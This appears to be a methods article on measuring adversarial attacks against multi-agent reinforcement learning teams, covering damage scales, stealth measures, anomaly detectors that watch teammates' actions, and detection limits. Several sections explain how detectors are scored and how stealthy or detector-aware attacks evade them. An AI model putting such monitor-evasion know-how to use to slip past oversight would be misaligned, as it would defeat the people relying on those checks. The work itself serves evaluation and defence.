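In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues print enough numbers to try several scales on the same attack. Their attack, AdapAM, picks one agent at each time step and falsifies its observations to induce a harmful action. They compared it with four others:

- the observation attack by Lin and colleagues, on one fixed agent;
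- AMI, the attack by Li, Guo and colleagues, which controls one fixed agent's actions;
- AMCA, which searches for the most important agents and perturbs their observations;
- MASafe, which adds random perturbations to the observations of every agent.

The eight tasks were four StarCraft maps, two football scenarios and two particle tasks. For each task, the researchers attacked a normal team, trained with QMIX, and a robust team, trained with a method called ROMANCE that exposes the team to attackers during training. In their main comparison, the attacks struck at every time step. These are AdapAM's results against the normal teams, with the losses worked out from the published returns:

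| Task | Clean return | Attacked return | Raw loss | Loss as % of clean return | Drop in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 20 | 9.02 | 10.98 | 55% | 100 |
| StarCraft, 8m | 20 | 9.57 | 10.43 | 52% | 100 |
| StarCraft, bane_vs_bane | 20 | 13.21 | 6.79 | 34% | 78 |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 19.24 | 13.87 | 5.37 | 28% | 66 |
| Football, counterattack | 5.21 | 0.56 | 4.65 | 89% | 100 |
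| Football, 3_vs_1 | 5.43 | 0.99 | 4.44 | 82% | 100 |
| Particles, Spread | −546.99 | −1059.49 | 512.50 | 94% | none defined |
| Particles, Reference | −9.72 | −38.80 | 29.08 | 299% | none defined |

Spread suffers the most damage by raw return loss, but Reference suffers the most by percentage. On the StarCraft map 1c3s5z, the team lost 55% of its return and every battle. The football teams also stopped winning altogether, but they lost over 80% of their return. The StarCraft team kept more of its return because it earns reward for damaging enemies even in battles it loses.

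The 299% loss for Reference is mostly due to where the return scale has its zero. In this task, two agents must each reach a landmark that only the partner knows. In the source code of PettingZoo, a library of test environments, an agent's reward is minus its distance from its target, so the best possible return is 0. A loss of 299% therefore means that the agents were about four times as far from their targets as without the attack. The same attacked return would be a larger percentage loss for a better team: 676% if the clean return were −5, and infinite if it were 0. If the designers had added 100 points to every return, the same attack would have produced a loss of 32%.

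A floor helps here, but the rules don't set one, because the code doesn't limit how far an agent can move. One option is to use the return of a team that never moves. Agents and landmarks start at random points in a square with sides of length 2, so a motionless agent is on average 1.04 from its target. An episode lasts 25 steps by default. If Chen and colleagues used these settings and averaged the two agents' rewards, the motionless team's return would be about −26.1 and the floor-based loss 178%, meaning the attacked team did worse than if it had stood still. If they added the rewards instead, the motionless team's return would be about −52.1 and the loss 69%. The same two published returns can therefore give a loss of 299%, 178% or 69%, depending on how it is calculated.

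The football returns are hard to interpret for a similar reason. They exceed 5, although the standard reward functions allow at most 1 or 2 when the first goal ends the episode. The experiment probably used a different scale, and zero may not be the right floor for it.

### What the win rate adds and hides

The win rate needs no floor and is easy to understand, but it can't fall below zero. On 1c3s5z, three of the five attacks left the normal team with no wins at all, although its returns differed:

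| Attack on 1c3s5z | Attacked return | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| AdapAM | 9.02 | 0% |
| MASafe | 9.36 | 0% |
| AMCA | 10.34 | 0% |
| AMI | 12.27 | 17% |
| Lin and colleagues' attack | 13.68 | 25% |

The three scales based on return rank these attacks in the same order. Chen and colleagues give only averages in this comparison, without intervals, so it is unclear whether the differences in return between the three strongest attacks are real.

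A measured win rate of 0% also doesn't prove that the team can never win. Samvelyan and colleagues tested their StarCraft teams on 32 episodes at a time, which is now the most common number in the field. A team that truly wins 9% of its battles will still lose all 32 about one time in twenty. Over 320 episodes, a team that truly wins 0.9% has about the same chance of losing them all.

The StarCraft benchmark also has an optional reward function that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A team that wins a share $w$ of its battles then has an expected undiscounted return of $w - (1 - w) = 2w - 1$, so the return and the win rate can each be calculated from the other, and the raw loss is twice the drop in $w$. The percentage scale still fails because it divides by the clean return, which is 0 for a team that wins half its battles. With a floor of −1, the floor-based loss is the share of its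 clean wins that the team loses under attack.

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recommends always reporting the return, which every task has, together with the task's own measure, such as the win rate. This is good advice for attacks, because the win rate shows whether the team still does its job, and the return can distinguish between attacks that all reduce the win rate to zero.

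### A robust team can lose less and still end up worse

In the 3_vs_1 football scenario, AdapAM reduced the normal team's return from 5.43 to 0.99 and the robust team's from 5.06 to 0.87. The robust team lost less, 4.19 points against 4.44, but its return was lower both before and after the attack. The drop in win rate is misleading in the same way. Neither team won under attack, so the robust team's drop was smaller, 98 percentage points against 100, only because it won slightly less often to begin with. As a share of its original return, the robust team lost slightly more, 83% against 82%.

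The gap between the two losses has two parts:

$$D_{\text{normal}} - D_{\text{robust}} = \left(J_{\text{clean}}^{\text{normal}} - J_{\text{clean}}^{\text{robust}}\right) + \left(J_{\text{adv}}^{\text{robust}} - J_{\text{adv}}^{\text{normal}}\right).$$

The first bracket is the clean return that the robust team gave up, and the second is the protection it gained. A paper that prints only $D$ credits the defence with both. The split for four of the tasks looks like this:

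| Task | Normal team | Robust team | Reduction in $D$ | Clean return given up | Protection gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 20 to 9.02 | 19.06 to 9.12 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 19.24 to 13.87 | 18.55 to 14.33 | 1.15 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Football, 3_vs_1 | 5.43 to 0.99 | 5.06 to 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.37 | −0.12 |
| Reference | −9.72 to −38.80 | −11.06 to −36.49 | 3.65 | 1.34 | 2.31 |

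Robust training reduced $D$ on all eight tasks, but it raised the attacked return on only six, the exceptions being the two football scenarios. On 1c3s5z, nine tenths of the apparent improvement in $D$ came from the robust team's weaker play when not under attack. The differences in attacked return are small enough that some may be noise.

Which team to deploy depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker strikes in a fraction $p$ of episodes, a team's expected return is $(1-p)J_{\text{clean}} + pJ_{\text{adv}}$. On 1c3s5z, the robust team has the higher expected return only if the attacker strikes in more than 90% of episodes. On Reference, the threshold is 37%, and in the 3_vs_1 scenario the robust team is never the better choice. Papers need to report both the clean and the attacked return, because this calculation can't be done from a loss alone, whatever its scale.

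### Averaging over tasks

Many papers report a single average over tasks. An average of raw losses mostly reflects the task with the largest loss. AdapAM's mean raw loss over its eight tasks is 73 points, and Spread accounts for 88% of the total. The mean percentage loss is 92%, but it drops to 62% when the Reference task is excluded.

Gorsane and colleagues, who reviewed 75 papers on cooperative teams, propose instead to rescale each return $G$ to $(G - G_{\min})/(G_{\max} - G_{\min})$, where the minimum and maximum come from the algorithms under comparison on that task. They then take the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. Extreme scores don't affect this mean, and it varies less from sample to sample than the median does. The interquartile mean of AdapAM's eight percentages, without rescaling, is 70%.

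Their rescaling works less well for attacks, because the lowest return in the range then depends on which attacks a paper compares. On 1c3s5z, AMI reduced the return from 20 to 12.27. That loss is 70% of the range between the clean team's return and the lowest return under any of the five attacks. If AMI were compared only with the attack by Lin and colleagues, which did less damage, the same loss would be 100% of the range.

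Dividing by a fixed range avoids this problem. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for control agents that learn a model of their environment, divides returns by 1,000 on one family of tasks and success rates by 1 on another. A fixed range also keeps weak agents from looking good. An agent whose return is 600 with or without an attack scores 0.6 when that return is divided by 1,000, but would score 1.0 if it were divided by the agent's own clean return.

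Even with a sound scale, the choice of tasks can decide the result. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original StarCraft benchmark data, in which QMIX beat an older training algorithm, VDN, over 14 maps. When they kept only six maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the difference in performance disappeared and VDN appeared to learn faster. Six was a typical number of maps for a published paper.

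The comparison between AdapAM and MASafe shows the same sensitivity. AdapAM reduced the return more on the two StarCraft maps with small teams, and MASafe reduced it more on the two with large teams. Averaged over all four maps, AdapAM is ahead by percentage of return (42.2% against 42.0%), and MASafe is ahead by drop in win rate (87 points against 86). The two attacks are practically tied, but a paper could name either one the winner by reporting only one of these averages.

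A range of losses across tasks needs as much care as an average. *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2022) reports that attacks that took over one member of a team reduced the team's reward by "at least 33% and at most 89.6%". The 33% is from a navigation task in which three agents must cover three landmarks, and the 89.6% is from a StarCraft map with three soldiers a side. The same type of attack produced both figures, so the range doesn't separate weak attacks from strong ones.

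The navigation team was badly affected despite the 33% figure. When the attacker knew the agents' policies, the average number of covered landmarks fell from 1.61 to 0.56, a drop of 65%. Making the captured agent act at random was slightly more damaging by this measure, leaving 0.50 landmarks covered, although Liu and colleagues judged the known-policy attack the strongest of their attacks by its effect on reward.

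Averaging return over attackers can also hide severe failures. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested agents against many versions of learned attacks. One agent failed catastrophically against some attackers, yet had a higher mean and median return than another that never failed that badly. The paper recommends using the lowest return, or the average return over the worst few per cent of attackers, and notes that the lowest return alone can be too cautious where failures matter less. The interquartile mean would be a poor choice here because it discards the worst cases.

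### Teams without a reward function

Teams of language-model agents usually have no reward function, so evaluators need a substitute for return loss. If the task has a clear right answer, they can use the drop in the share of tasks solved, which works like a drop in win rate. Otherwise, they can measure how far the attacked team's result lies from that of an unattacked baseline run. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten agents running on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 1 and exchanged it with its neighbours until the team agreed on a common value. When some agents sent false numbers, the honest agents finished on average 0.1251 away from their baseline values, and a defence reduced this to 0.0129. A team that settles on a different number has still reached agreement,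 so the deviation is not necessarily damage. Language models also vary from run to run, and the measure counts every deviation as positive, so it would be above zero even without an attack. Evaluators can control for this by measuring the deviation between two unattacked runs.

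## Measuring how detectable an attack is

Researchers measure an attack's stealth by how much it changes the victim's inputs, how far it shifts the victim's behaviour from normal, or how often a particular detector catches it. These measures can rank the same attacks differently, and a detector's results also depend on its settings.

### The size of the perturbation

An agent's observation is a list of numbers, so a perturbation to it is a list of changes. A norm turns that list into one number. Suppose an attacker changes three features of an observation by 0.1, −0.3 and 0. The usual norms give:

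| Norm | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | number of features changed | 2 |
| $L_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | 0.4 |
| $L_2$ (Euclidean) | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.32 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest absolute change | 0.3 |

Different norms can rank the same perturbations differently. Changing ten features by 0.1 each is a smaller perturbation than this one under $L_\infty$ (0.1 against 0.3) but a larger one under $L_1$ (1.0 against 0.4). A reported perturbation size therefore means little unless the paper names the norm.

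*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, the AdapAM paper, uses two of these measures. Its attack searches for false observations that are close to the true ones in Euclidean distance, but the paper reports stealth in $L_\infty$. The printed formula for $L_\infty$ also omits the absolute values, so it would ignore the large decrease in the example above and give a size of 0.1. The published sizes are correct only if the code took absolute values.

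Norms became popular in research on image classifiers, where, as *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) points out, a small change to the pixels stands in for a change that people can't see. Nobody looks at a StarCraft agent's observations that way. A change of 0.3 to an enemy's position might pass for normal, but the same change to a feature that is always 0 or 1 produces an impossible value.

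A norm for one observation also omits how many agents the attacker perturbs and how often. An attack that controls the victim's actions directly has no perturbation size, so Chen and colleagues give none for AMI, the only attack of this kind in their comparison.

### Divergence from normal behaviour

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $N(a)$ is the probability that an agent normally takes action $a$, and $M(a)$ is the probability under attack, the divergence is

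$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,N) = \sum_a M(a)\,\ln\frac{M(a)}{N(a)}.$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

Take an agent with two actions. It normally shoots with probability 0.8 and moves with probability 0.2, but under attack it does each with probability 0.5. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,N) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = -0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223.$$

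Swapping the two distributions gives 0.193, so the order matters. Niu and colleagues put the attacked behaviour first, and Franzmeyer and colleagues put the normal behaviour first.

If the attacked behaviour is the first argument, the divergence is infinite whenever the attack makes the agent do something it would normally never do. This is a problem for teams trained with QMIX. After training, their agents are usually set to always take the action they rate highest, so every other action has probability zero and a single changed action makes the divergence infinite. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the behaviour with an observer's prediction, since an observer is rarely certain which action the agent will take.

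The expected divergences of the individual steps add up over an episode, provided each step's probabilities account for what happened before. Ten steps like the one in the example give a total of 2.23. Niu and colleagues define stealth as the inverse of this total, averaged over the hostile agents, but they measure it with a detector in their experiments.

The KL divergence is useful because it limits what any detector can achieve. Franzmeyer and colleagues give the standard result. If a detector has false alarm rate $\alpha$ and misses a share $\beta$ of attacks, then

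$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(N\,\|\,M).$$

In the example, a detector that sees one action and has a false alarm rate of 5% can catch at most 29% of attacks. If it sees ten independent actions of this kind, the limit rises to 89%. A real detector may do much worse. For a single action and the same false alarm rate, the best possible detector raises an alarm on a quarter of the moves and never on a shot, and it catches only 12.5% of attacks. When the divergence is zero, no detector can do better than guessing.

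The limit applies only to the data that the two distributions describe. An attack that barely changes the victim's actions could still be obvious to someone who checks the victim's sensors.

### How a detector scores a teammate

The detector that Kazari and colleagues proposed in 2023 has the agents watch each other. Once the team is trained, each agent gets a neural network for each of its teammates, so a team of ten needs 90 networks. Each network uses the agent's own observations to predict how likely the teammate is to take each possible action next. Kazari and colleagues trained these networks on 20,000 episodes of normal play.

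At each step $t$, the detector compares the probability $p_t(a_t)$ of the action the teammate actually took with the probability of the likeliest action:

$$z_t = \ln\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}.$$

This value is 0 if the teammate took the action the network predicted as most likely, and negative otherwise. Dividing by the largest probability accounts for uncertain predictions. An action with a probability of 0.2 is suspicious if another action had 0.7, but not if five actions had 0.2 each.

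The normality score is the average of $z$ over the last $w$ steps, where $w$ is the length of the window. Early in an episode, it is the average over the steps so far. The observer flags the teammate when the score falls below a threshold. Here is an invented example with three possible actions:

| Step | Predicted: shoot, advance, retreat | Action taken | $z$ | Score, window of 3 | Score, all steps |
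|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | shoot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | advance | −1.25 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | retreat | −1.61 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | shoot | 0 | −0.95 | −0.72 |
| 5 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | shoot | 0 | −0.54 | −0.57 |
| 6 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | shoot | 0 | 0 | −0.48 |

At step 3, for instance, the score is $(0 - 1.25 - 1.61)/3 = -0.95$. With a threshold of −0.7, both versions raise alarms at steps 3 and 4. By step 6, the short window no longer includes the strange behaviour, but the average over all steps still does.

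A normal teammate doesn't usually score 0, because its actions vary. If it chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the network predicts these probabilities correctly, its average $z$ is −0.34. If all actions are equally likely, $z$ is 0 whatever the teammate does, so it can't be used to detect an attack. Kazari and colleagues saw this in the particle game Tag, where the agents' actions were almost uniformly random in the first few steps and their scores stayed near 0 with or without an attack.

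### From scores to detection rates

The threshold determines both the detection rate (the share of attacked episodes that the detector flags) and the false alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked episode a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

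Suppose the lowest scores in two clean episodes are −0.2 and −0.4, and the lowest scores in two attacked episodes are −0.3 and −0.9. The attacked episode has the lower score in three of the four possible pairs of one attacked and one clean episode, so the AUC is 0.75.

Kazari and colleagues tested their detector on two kinds of attack against one victim. One controls the victim's actions directly, and the other is the observation attack by Lin and colleagues. They ran 400 episodes per attack, averaged the scores over all steps so far, and counted an attack as detected once any teammate flagged the victim. The AUCs were:

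| Task | Direct control of actions | False observations |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, MMM | 1 | 0.999 |
| Particles, Tag | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging, 5 agents | 0.979 | 0.873 |

These are very good results, but an AUC averages over all false alarm rates, including many that nobody would accept in practice. It also doesn't account for how rare attacks are. If one episode in a thousand is attacked, a detector that catches every attack and has a false alarm rate of 1% will raise about ten false alarms for each real attack.

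Neither attack was designed to account for the detector. Kazari and colleagues also trained attacks against the detector, and in the foraging task one of them did as much damage as direct control with a detection rate of only about 20%. They suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to judge another, or that the task needs such precise cooperation that a small change in behaviour can ruin it. A high AUC against existing attacks therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch new ones.

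For agents with continuous actions, such as robots that set the force of a motor, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a way round the shifting baseline of normal scores. Their network predicts a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the teammate's actions. If the prediction is right and an action has $d$ components, the average $z$ is always $-d/2$ and its variance is $d/2$, whatever the situation. The detector can then add up departures from a known average, a method called CUSUM:

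$$c_t = \max\left(0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{-d/2 - z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}} - k\right),$$

where $k$ is a small allowance for normal variation. With $d = 2$ and $k = 0.5$, two steps with $z = -3$ raise the sum from 0 to 1.5 and then to 3. A normal step with $z = -1$ then lowers it to 2.5. The detector raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold, and it keeps another sum for actions that are suspiciously close to the prediction. It had an AUC of over 0.95 against the most damaging attacks in all four test environments.

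Kazari and colleagues also report the time to detection, the average number of steps between the start of an attack and the alarm, because AUC doesn't measure speed. On the StarCraft map MMM, where ten units fight on each side and battles last at most 150 steps, the detector needed fewer than 10 steps at a false alarm rate close to 0. When the attack started at a random moment in the first half of the battle, the detector needed about 20 steps or fewer. Detection took a larger share of the episode in Tag, where episodes last 25 steps.

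If the detector misses an attack, the time to detection is counted as the number of steps up to the end of the episode. This makes average times hard to compare between attacks. A missed attack that ends the battle after 50 steps counts as 50 in the average, and one that lets it run for 120 steps counts as 120, although the detector failed equally in both cases. The time to detection therefore needs to be reported with the detection rate.

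*SafeCoop* (2025), on cooperative driving, combines accuracy and speed in one measure. It starts from the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attackers the detector correctly flags, $FP$ the number of innocent agents it flags and $FN$ the number of attackers it misses. The weight of each step's F1 score then shrinks by 5% per step, so a correct result at step 20 counts about a third as much as one at the start.

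### When the measures disagree

Chen and colleagues measured both the size of the perturbations and the F1 score of the 2023 detector for several attacks on the same teams. This makes it possible to check whether smaller perturbations are harder to detect. Two of the attacks were AMCA and the observation attack by Lin and colleagues. A lower number means more stealth on both measures:

| Task | Size, Lin | Size, AMCA | F1, Lin | F1, AMCA |
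|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| StarCraft, 8m | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| StarCraft, bane_vs_bane | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Football, counterattack | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Football, 3_vs_1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Particles, Spread | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Particles, Reference | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

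In all eight tasks, the attack by Lin and colleagues used smaller perturbations than AMCA but was easier to detect. Which attack appears stealthier therefore depends on whether perturbation sizes or F1 scores are reported. The differences in F1 are small, between 0.03 and 0.05, but consistent across tasks.

This can happen because the detector monitors only actions. A tiny change to an agent's inputs can trigger a very unusual action, while a large change may not affect the action at all. The results don't show whether this is the reason here.

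AdapAM had the smallest perturbations and the lowest F1 scores in every task, and MASafe had the largest perturbations and the highest F1 scores, so the measures agree about the extremes. However, they also disagree within AdapAM's results, where larger perturbations tended to have lower F1 scores (a correlation of −0.82 across the eight tasks). Its perturbations were largest on 27m_vs_30m (0.19), where it was also hardest to detect (an F1 score of 0.36).

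The F1 score also has a weakness, because it depends on how many agents are under attack. For example, suppose a detector flags 90% of victims and 10% of normal agents. In a team of 27 with one victim, it correctly flags 0.9 agents on average and wrongly flags 2.6, for an F1 score of about 0.40. If all 27 are victims, it can't flag any agent wrongly, and its F1 score is 0.95. On 27m_vs_30m, AdapAM, which attacks one agent at a time, had an F1 score of 0.36, while MASafe, which attacks all of them, had 0.91. If Chen and colleagues counted agent by agent, much of that gap could come from the number of victims. That number can't fully explain AdapAM's low score, since the attack by Lin and colleagues also has a single victim and scored 0.62.

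### Exposure intensity

Niu and colleagues use the 2023 detector in another way. They count the alarms $C_i$ that each hostile agent $i$ sets off, add them up over the set $\mathcal{M}$ of hostile agents, and divide by the number of steps $T$ in the episode:

$$\text{exposure intensity} = \frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}} C_i}{T}.$$

Their default settings are a window of 3 and a threshold of −0.3. They compare three attacks in which the hostile agents share their observations. In the collective attack, all of them misbehave at every step. In the disguised attack, they misbehave together but only at some steps. In the spied attack, each agent switches independently between misbehaving and acting normally while it collects information. The spied attack had the lowest exposure intensity in every test, so Niu and colleagues consider it the stealthiest.

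Exposure intensity is a sum over agents, so it tends to grow with their number. On the map 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z, the spied attack scored 1.29 with two hostile agents, 1.41 with three and 1.45 with four, or 0.65, 0.47 and 0.36 per agent. Niu and colleagues conclude that exposure rises with the number of hostile agents, but only the group's total alarms per step rose, and only slightly, while the number per agent fell sharply.

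Exposure intensity was introduced because the usual detection rate, the share of steps with an alarm, was thought to be unfair when strong attacks end battles early. But exposure intensity also divides by episode length. With one hostile agent, the two measures are identical, so exposure intensity can't remove a bias caused by episode length.

Niu and colleagues also give the average length of battles on the map MMM, which allows a rough check. Multiplying exposure intensity by average length gives the approximate number of alarms per battle:

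| Hostile agents | Attack | Exposure intensity | Average steps | Alarms per battle, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Collective | 1.64 | 55 | 91 |
| 2 | Disguised | 1.56 | 75 | 117 |
| 2 | Spied | 1.31 | 127 | 166 |
| 3 | Collective | 2.30 | 52 | 118 |
| 3 | Disguised | 1.69 | 62 | 105 |
| 3 | Spied | 1.49 | 97 | 145 |
| 4 | Collective | 3.03 | 50 | 152 |
| 4 | Disguised | 2.29 | 55 | 127 |
| 4 | Spied | 2.07 | 96 | 199 |

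The spied attack has the lowest exposure intensity but sets off the most alarms per battle, whatever the number of hostile agents. With two hostile agents, the ranking by alarms per battle is the exact reverse of the ranking by exposure intensity. Battles under the spied attack last more than twice as long as those under the collective attack, which leaves more time for alarms.

Both rankings are correct. The collective attack is the most likely to show an alarm when someone checks the team at a random moment, while the spied attack produces the most alarms to review after the battle. Someone who steps in at the first alarm needs to know how soon it comes. The share of battles with an alarm in, say, the first 30 steps would measure this better, since it hardly depends on when the battle ends.

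At these settings, none of the three attacks is hard to notice. Two hostile agents can set off at most two alarms per step, so an exposure intensity of 1.31 means at least one alarm in at least 66% of the steps. This would be strong evidence that the attacks are detectable if normal agents rarely set off the detector, but the threshold of −0.3 is high. In the earlier example of an agent with three possible actions, perfectly normal behaviour had an average score of −0.34, which is below the threshold. Niu and colleagues compare only attacks, so we would also need a figure for unattacked agents at the same settings to tell how many of the alarms are due to the attacks.

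One unusual action can also set off several alarms, because it stays in the window for several steps. With a window of 3 and a threshold of −0.3, two unusual actions in the example table would set off four alarms.

Exposure intensity seems to depend mostly on how often the hostile agents misbehave. Niu and colleagues compared the disguised attack with one that misbehaved equally often but at random moments, and the two had similar exposure intensities. Some attacks that made no attempt at stealth scored lower than the disguised attack. With four hostile agents on MMM, two of the five older attacks scored 1.72 and 1.73, while the disguised attack scored 2.07.

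### Thresholds, windows and false alarms

Niu and colleagues tested how much the detector's settings matter by keeping one attack fixed, the collective attack with three hostile agents, and varying the threshold from −6 to 1 and the window from a single step to the whole episode. With a low enough threshold, the attack's exposure intensity was close to 0. It rose quickly with the threshold and then levelled off, because the normality score can't be higher than 0. A threshold above 0 therefore flags every agent at every step, which gives three hostile agents an exposure intensity of exactly 3.

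Niu and colleagues found that a longer window slows detection, while Kazari and colleagues found on MMM that a window that is too short slows it. Their results differ because they held different things constant. Niu and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, so a longer window smoothed out brief departures from normal and reduced both true and false alarms. Kazari and colleagues kept the false alarm rate at 1% by adjusting the threshold. A score over a short window fluctuates a lot even without an attack, so the threshold has to be very low to avoid false alarms, and real attacks take longer to reach it. Fixing the false alarm rate is the fairer comparison, because otherwise changing the window also changes how readily the detector raises an alarm.

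A false alarm rate per episode still depends on how long the episodes are. If a detector has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently, it will raise one in about 5% of 55-step battles and 12% of 127-step battles. Research on detecting changes in data streams avoids this problem by using the average run length, the expected number of steps before the first alarm when nothing is wrong. For this detector it is 1,000 steps, however long the battles last. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey, pairs the average run length with the average delay between a change and the alarm, usually in the worst case.

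The average run length and the KL divergence together limit how fast detection can be. *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* (2025) proves a bound of a standard kind, in which the shortest possible delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length and shrinks in proportion as the divergence rises:

$$\text{delay} \gtrsim \frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,N)}.$$

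The bound holds for long run lengths. For the agent that switches from shooting 80% of the time to 50%, with a divergence of 0.223 per step, it gives a detection delay of about 31 steps for an average run length of 1,000 and 41 steps for 10,000. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about ten steps to the delay. But in a battle that lasts 55 steps, detecting the attack after 31 may be too late to save the team.

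*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) points out that the classical results assume the behaviour after the change does not depend on the detector's false alarm setting. That assumption is reasonable for a machine that wears out, but less so for an attacker who knows the setting.

An evaluator can also monitor the team's results instead of its behaviour. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an alarm that tracks whether each episode ends in a safety failure. It compares how likely the results are under a raised failure rate with how likely they are under the highest rate considered normal, and sounds when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$ (100 for $\alpha = 0.01$). The chance of any false alarm over the whole deployment is then at most $\alpha$, even if the episodes are not independent.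 Failures can exceed the normal rate before the alarm sounds, but the number of excess failures has a proven limit that grows roughly with the square root of the planned number of episodes.

### The same attack under different detectors

A detector that gives each agent a suspicion score also needs a rule for how many agents to flag. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tested several detectors on simulated grids of 25 and 100 traffic lights, where each light was an agent and some were faulty or hostile. The detectors ranked the lights by suspicion and flagged as many as were actually bad. An operator wouldn't know that number, and the paper leaves choosing a threshold for real use to later work.

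Even with this help, a detector with a high AUC could still miss some of the bad agents. On the larger grid, with 10% of the lights stuck on one phase, the best detector had an AUC of 0.982 but an F1 score of 0.76. When a detector flags exactly as many agents as are bad, it misses one bad agent for each good one it flags, so its F1 score equals the share of bad agents it finds. Here it found about 7.6 of the 10 on average. An AUC of 0.982 means that, on average, 1.6 of the 90 good lights ranked above each bad one, which was enough to push some bad lights out of the top ten.

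If the operator had guessed that 30 lights were bad, even a perfect ranking would have flagged 20 good lights along with the 10 bad ones, giving an F1 score of 0.5.

Murimi's results also show that the choice of detector and the size of the team can change which attack looks stealthier. One version of BARD-MARL combines signs of unusual behaviour with data on how each light uses its communication links. These are its average AUCs over three shares of bad lights:

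| Grid | Lights with inverted queue data | Lights stuck on one phase |
|---|---|---|
| 25 lights | 0.752 | 0.364 |
| 100 lights | 0.388 | 0.742 |

On the small grid, the stuck lights were much harder to detect than the lights with inverted data, but on the large grid the reverse was true. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rank bad lights as less suspicious than good ones. Another version of the detector, which combines both kinds of evidence in a single anomaly test, detected the stuck lights much better on both grids (0.592 and 0.905). A claim that one attack is stealthier than another therefore needs to name the detector and the team.

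### When detection can be guaranteed

Detection also depends on how much the attacker and the agent each know. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a single agent whose attacker replaces its sensor readings with invented ones. The attacker has learned how the system behaves by watching it, and the agent has learned how much reward to expect from each action in each state. The detector averages the gaps between the rewards the agent expects and what it then experiences, and declares an attack if the largest average gap is too big.

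They proved that, given enough data, this detector catches the attack and avoids false alarms with high probability if and only if

$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\bar{\epsilon}.$$

Here $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest shift in expected value caused by the attacker's mistakes about the system, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\bar{\epsilon}$ is an upper estimate of the agent's own error. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the value used in the experiments, and an error of 0.5, the shift must exceed 1.4. The defender must therefore know the system sufficiently better than the attacker.

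The attacker makes smaller mistakes the longer it watches, so the defender has to keep learning too. Rani and Franceschetti proved that the defender's learning time must grow at least in proportion to the attacker's, whatever the detection method, and that proportional growth is enough for their own detector. They checked this in simulations of an agent that moves randomly along a row of 11 positions, with 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times. A straight line separated the combinations in which the agent usually detected the attack from those in which it usually didn't.

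The proof covers one agent with a small number of states, and nobody has shown that the same proportion holds for a team whose members watch each other. It still suggests that anyone reporting a detection rate for a learned attack should also report how much training the attacker and the detector had. An attack that looks stealthy to a detector trained on a few hundred episodes might be easy to catch for one trained on 20,000.

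## Measuring what an attack costs the attacker

Training time is only one of the things an attack uses up. Researchers count the attacker's costs in several units, and the attacker pays some of them once and others again in every episode:

| Cost | How to count it | When the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached | agents attacked at once, or different agents attacked over an episode | once to gain access, then every episode to use it |
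| Time steps attacked | number of steps, or share of the episode | every episode |
| Perturbation size | a norm | every attacked step |
| Samples or queries | environment steps observed, or requests to the policy | usually once, in advance |
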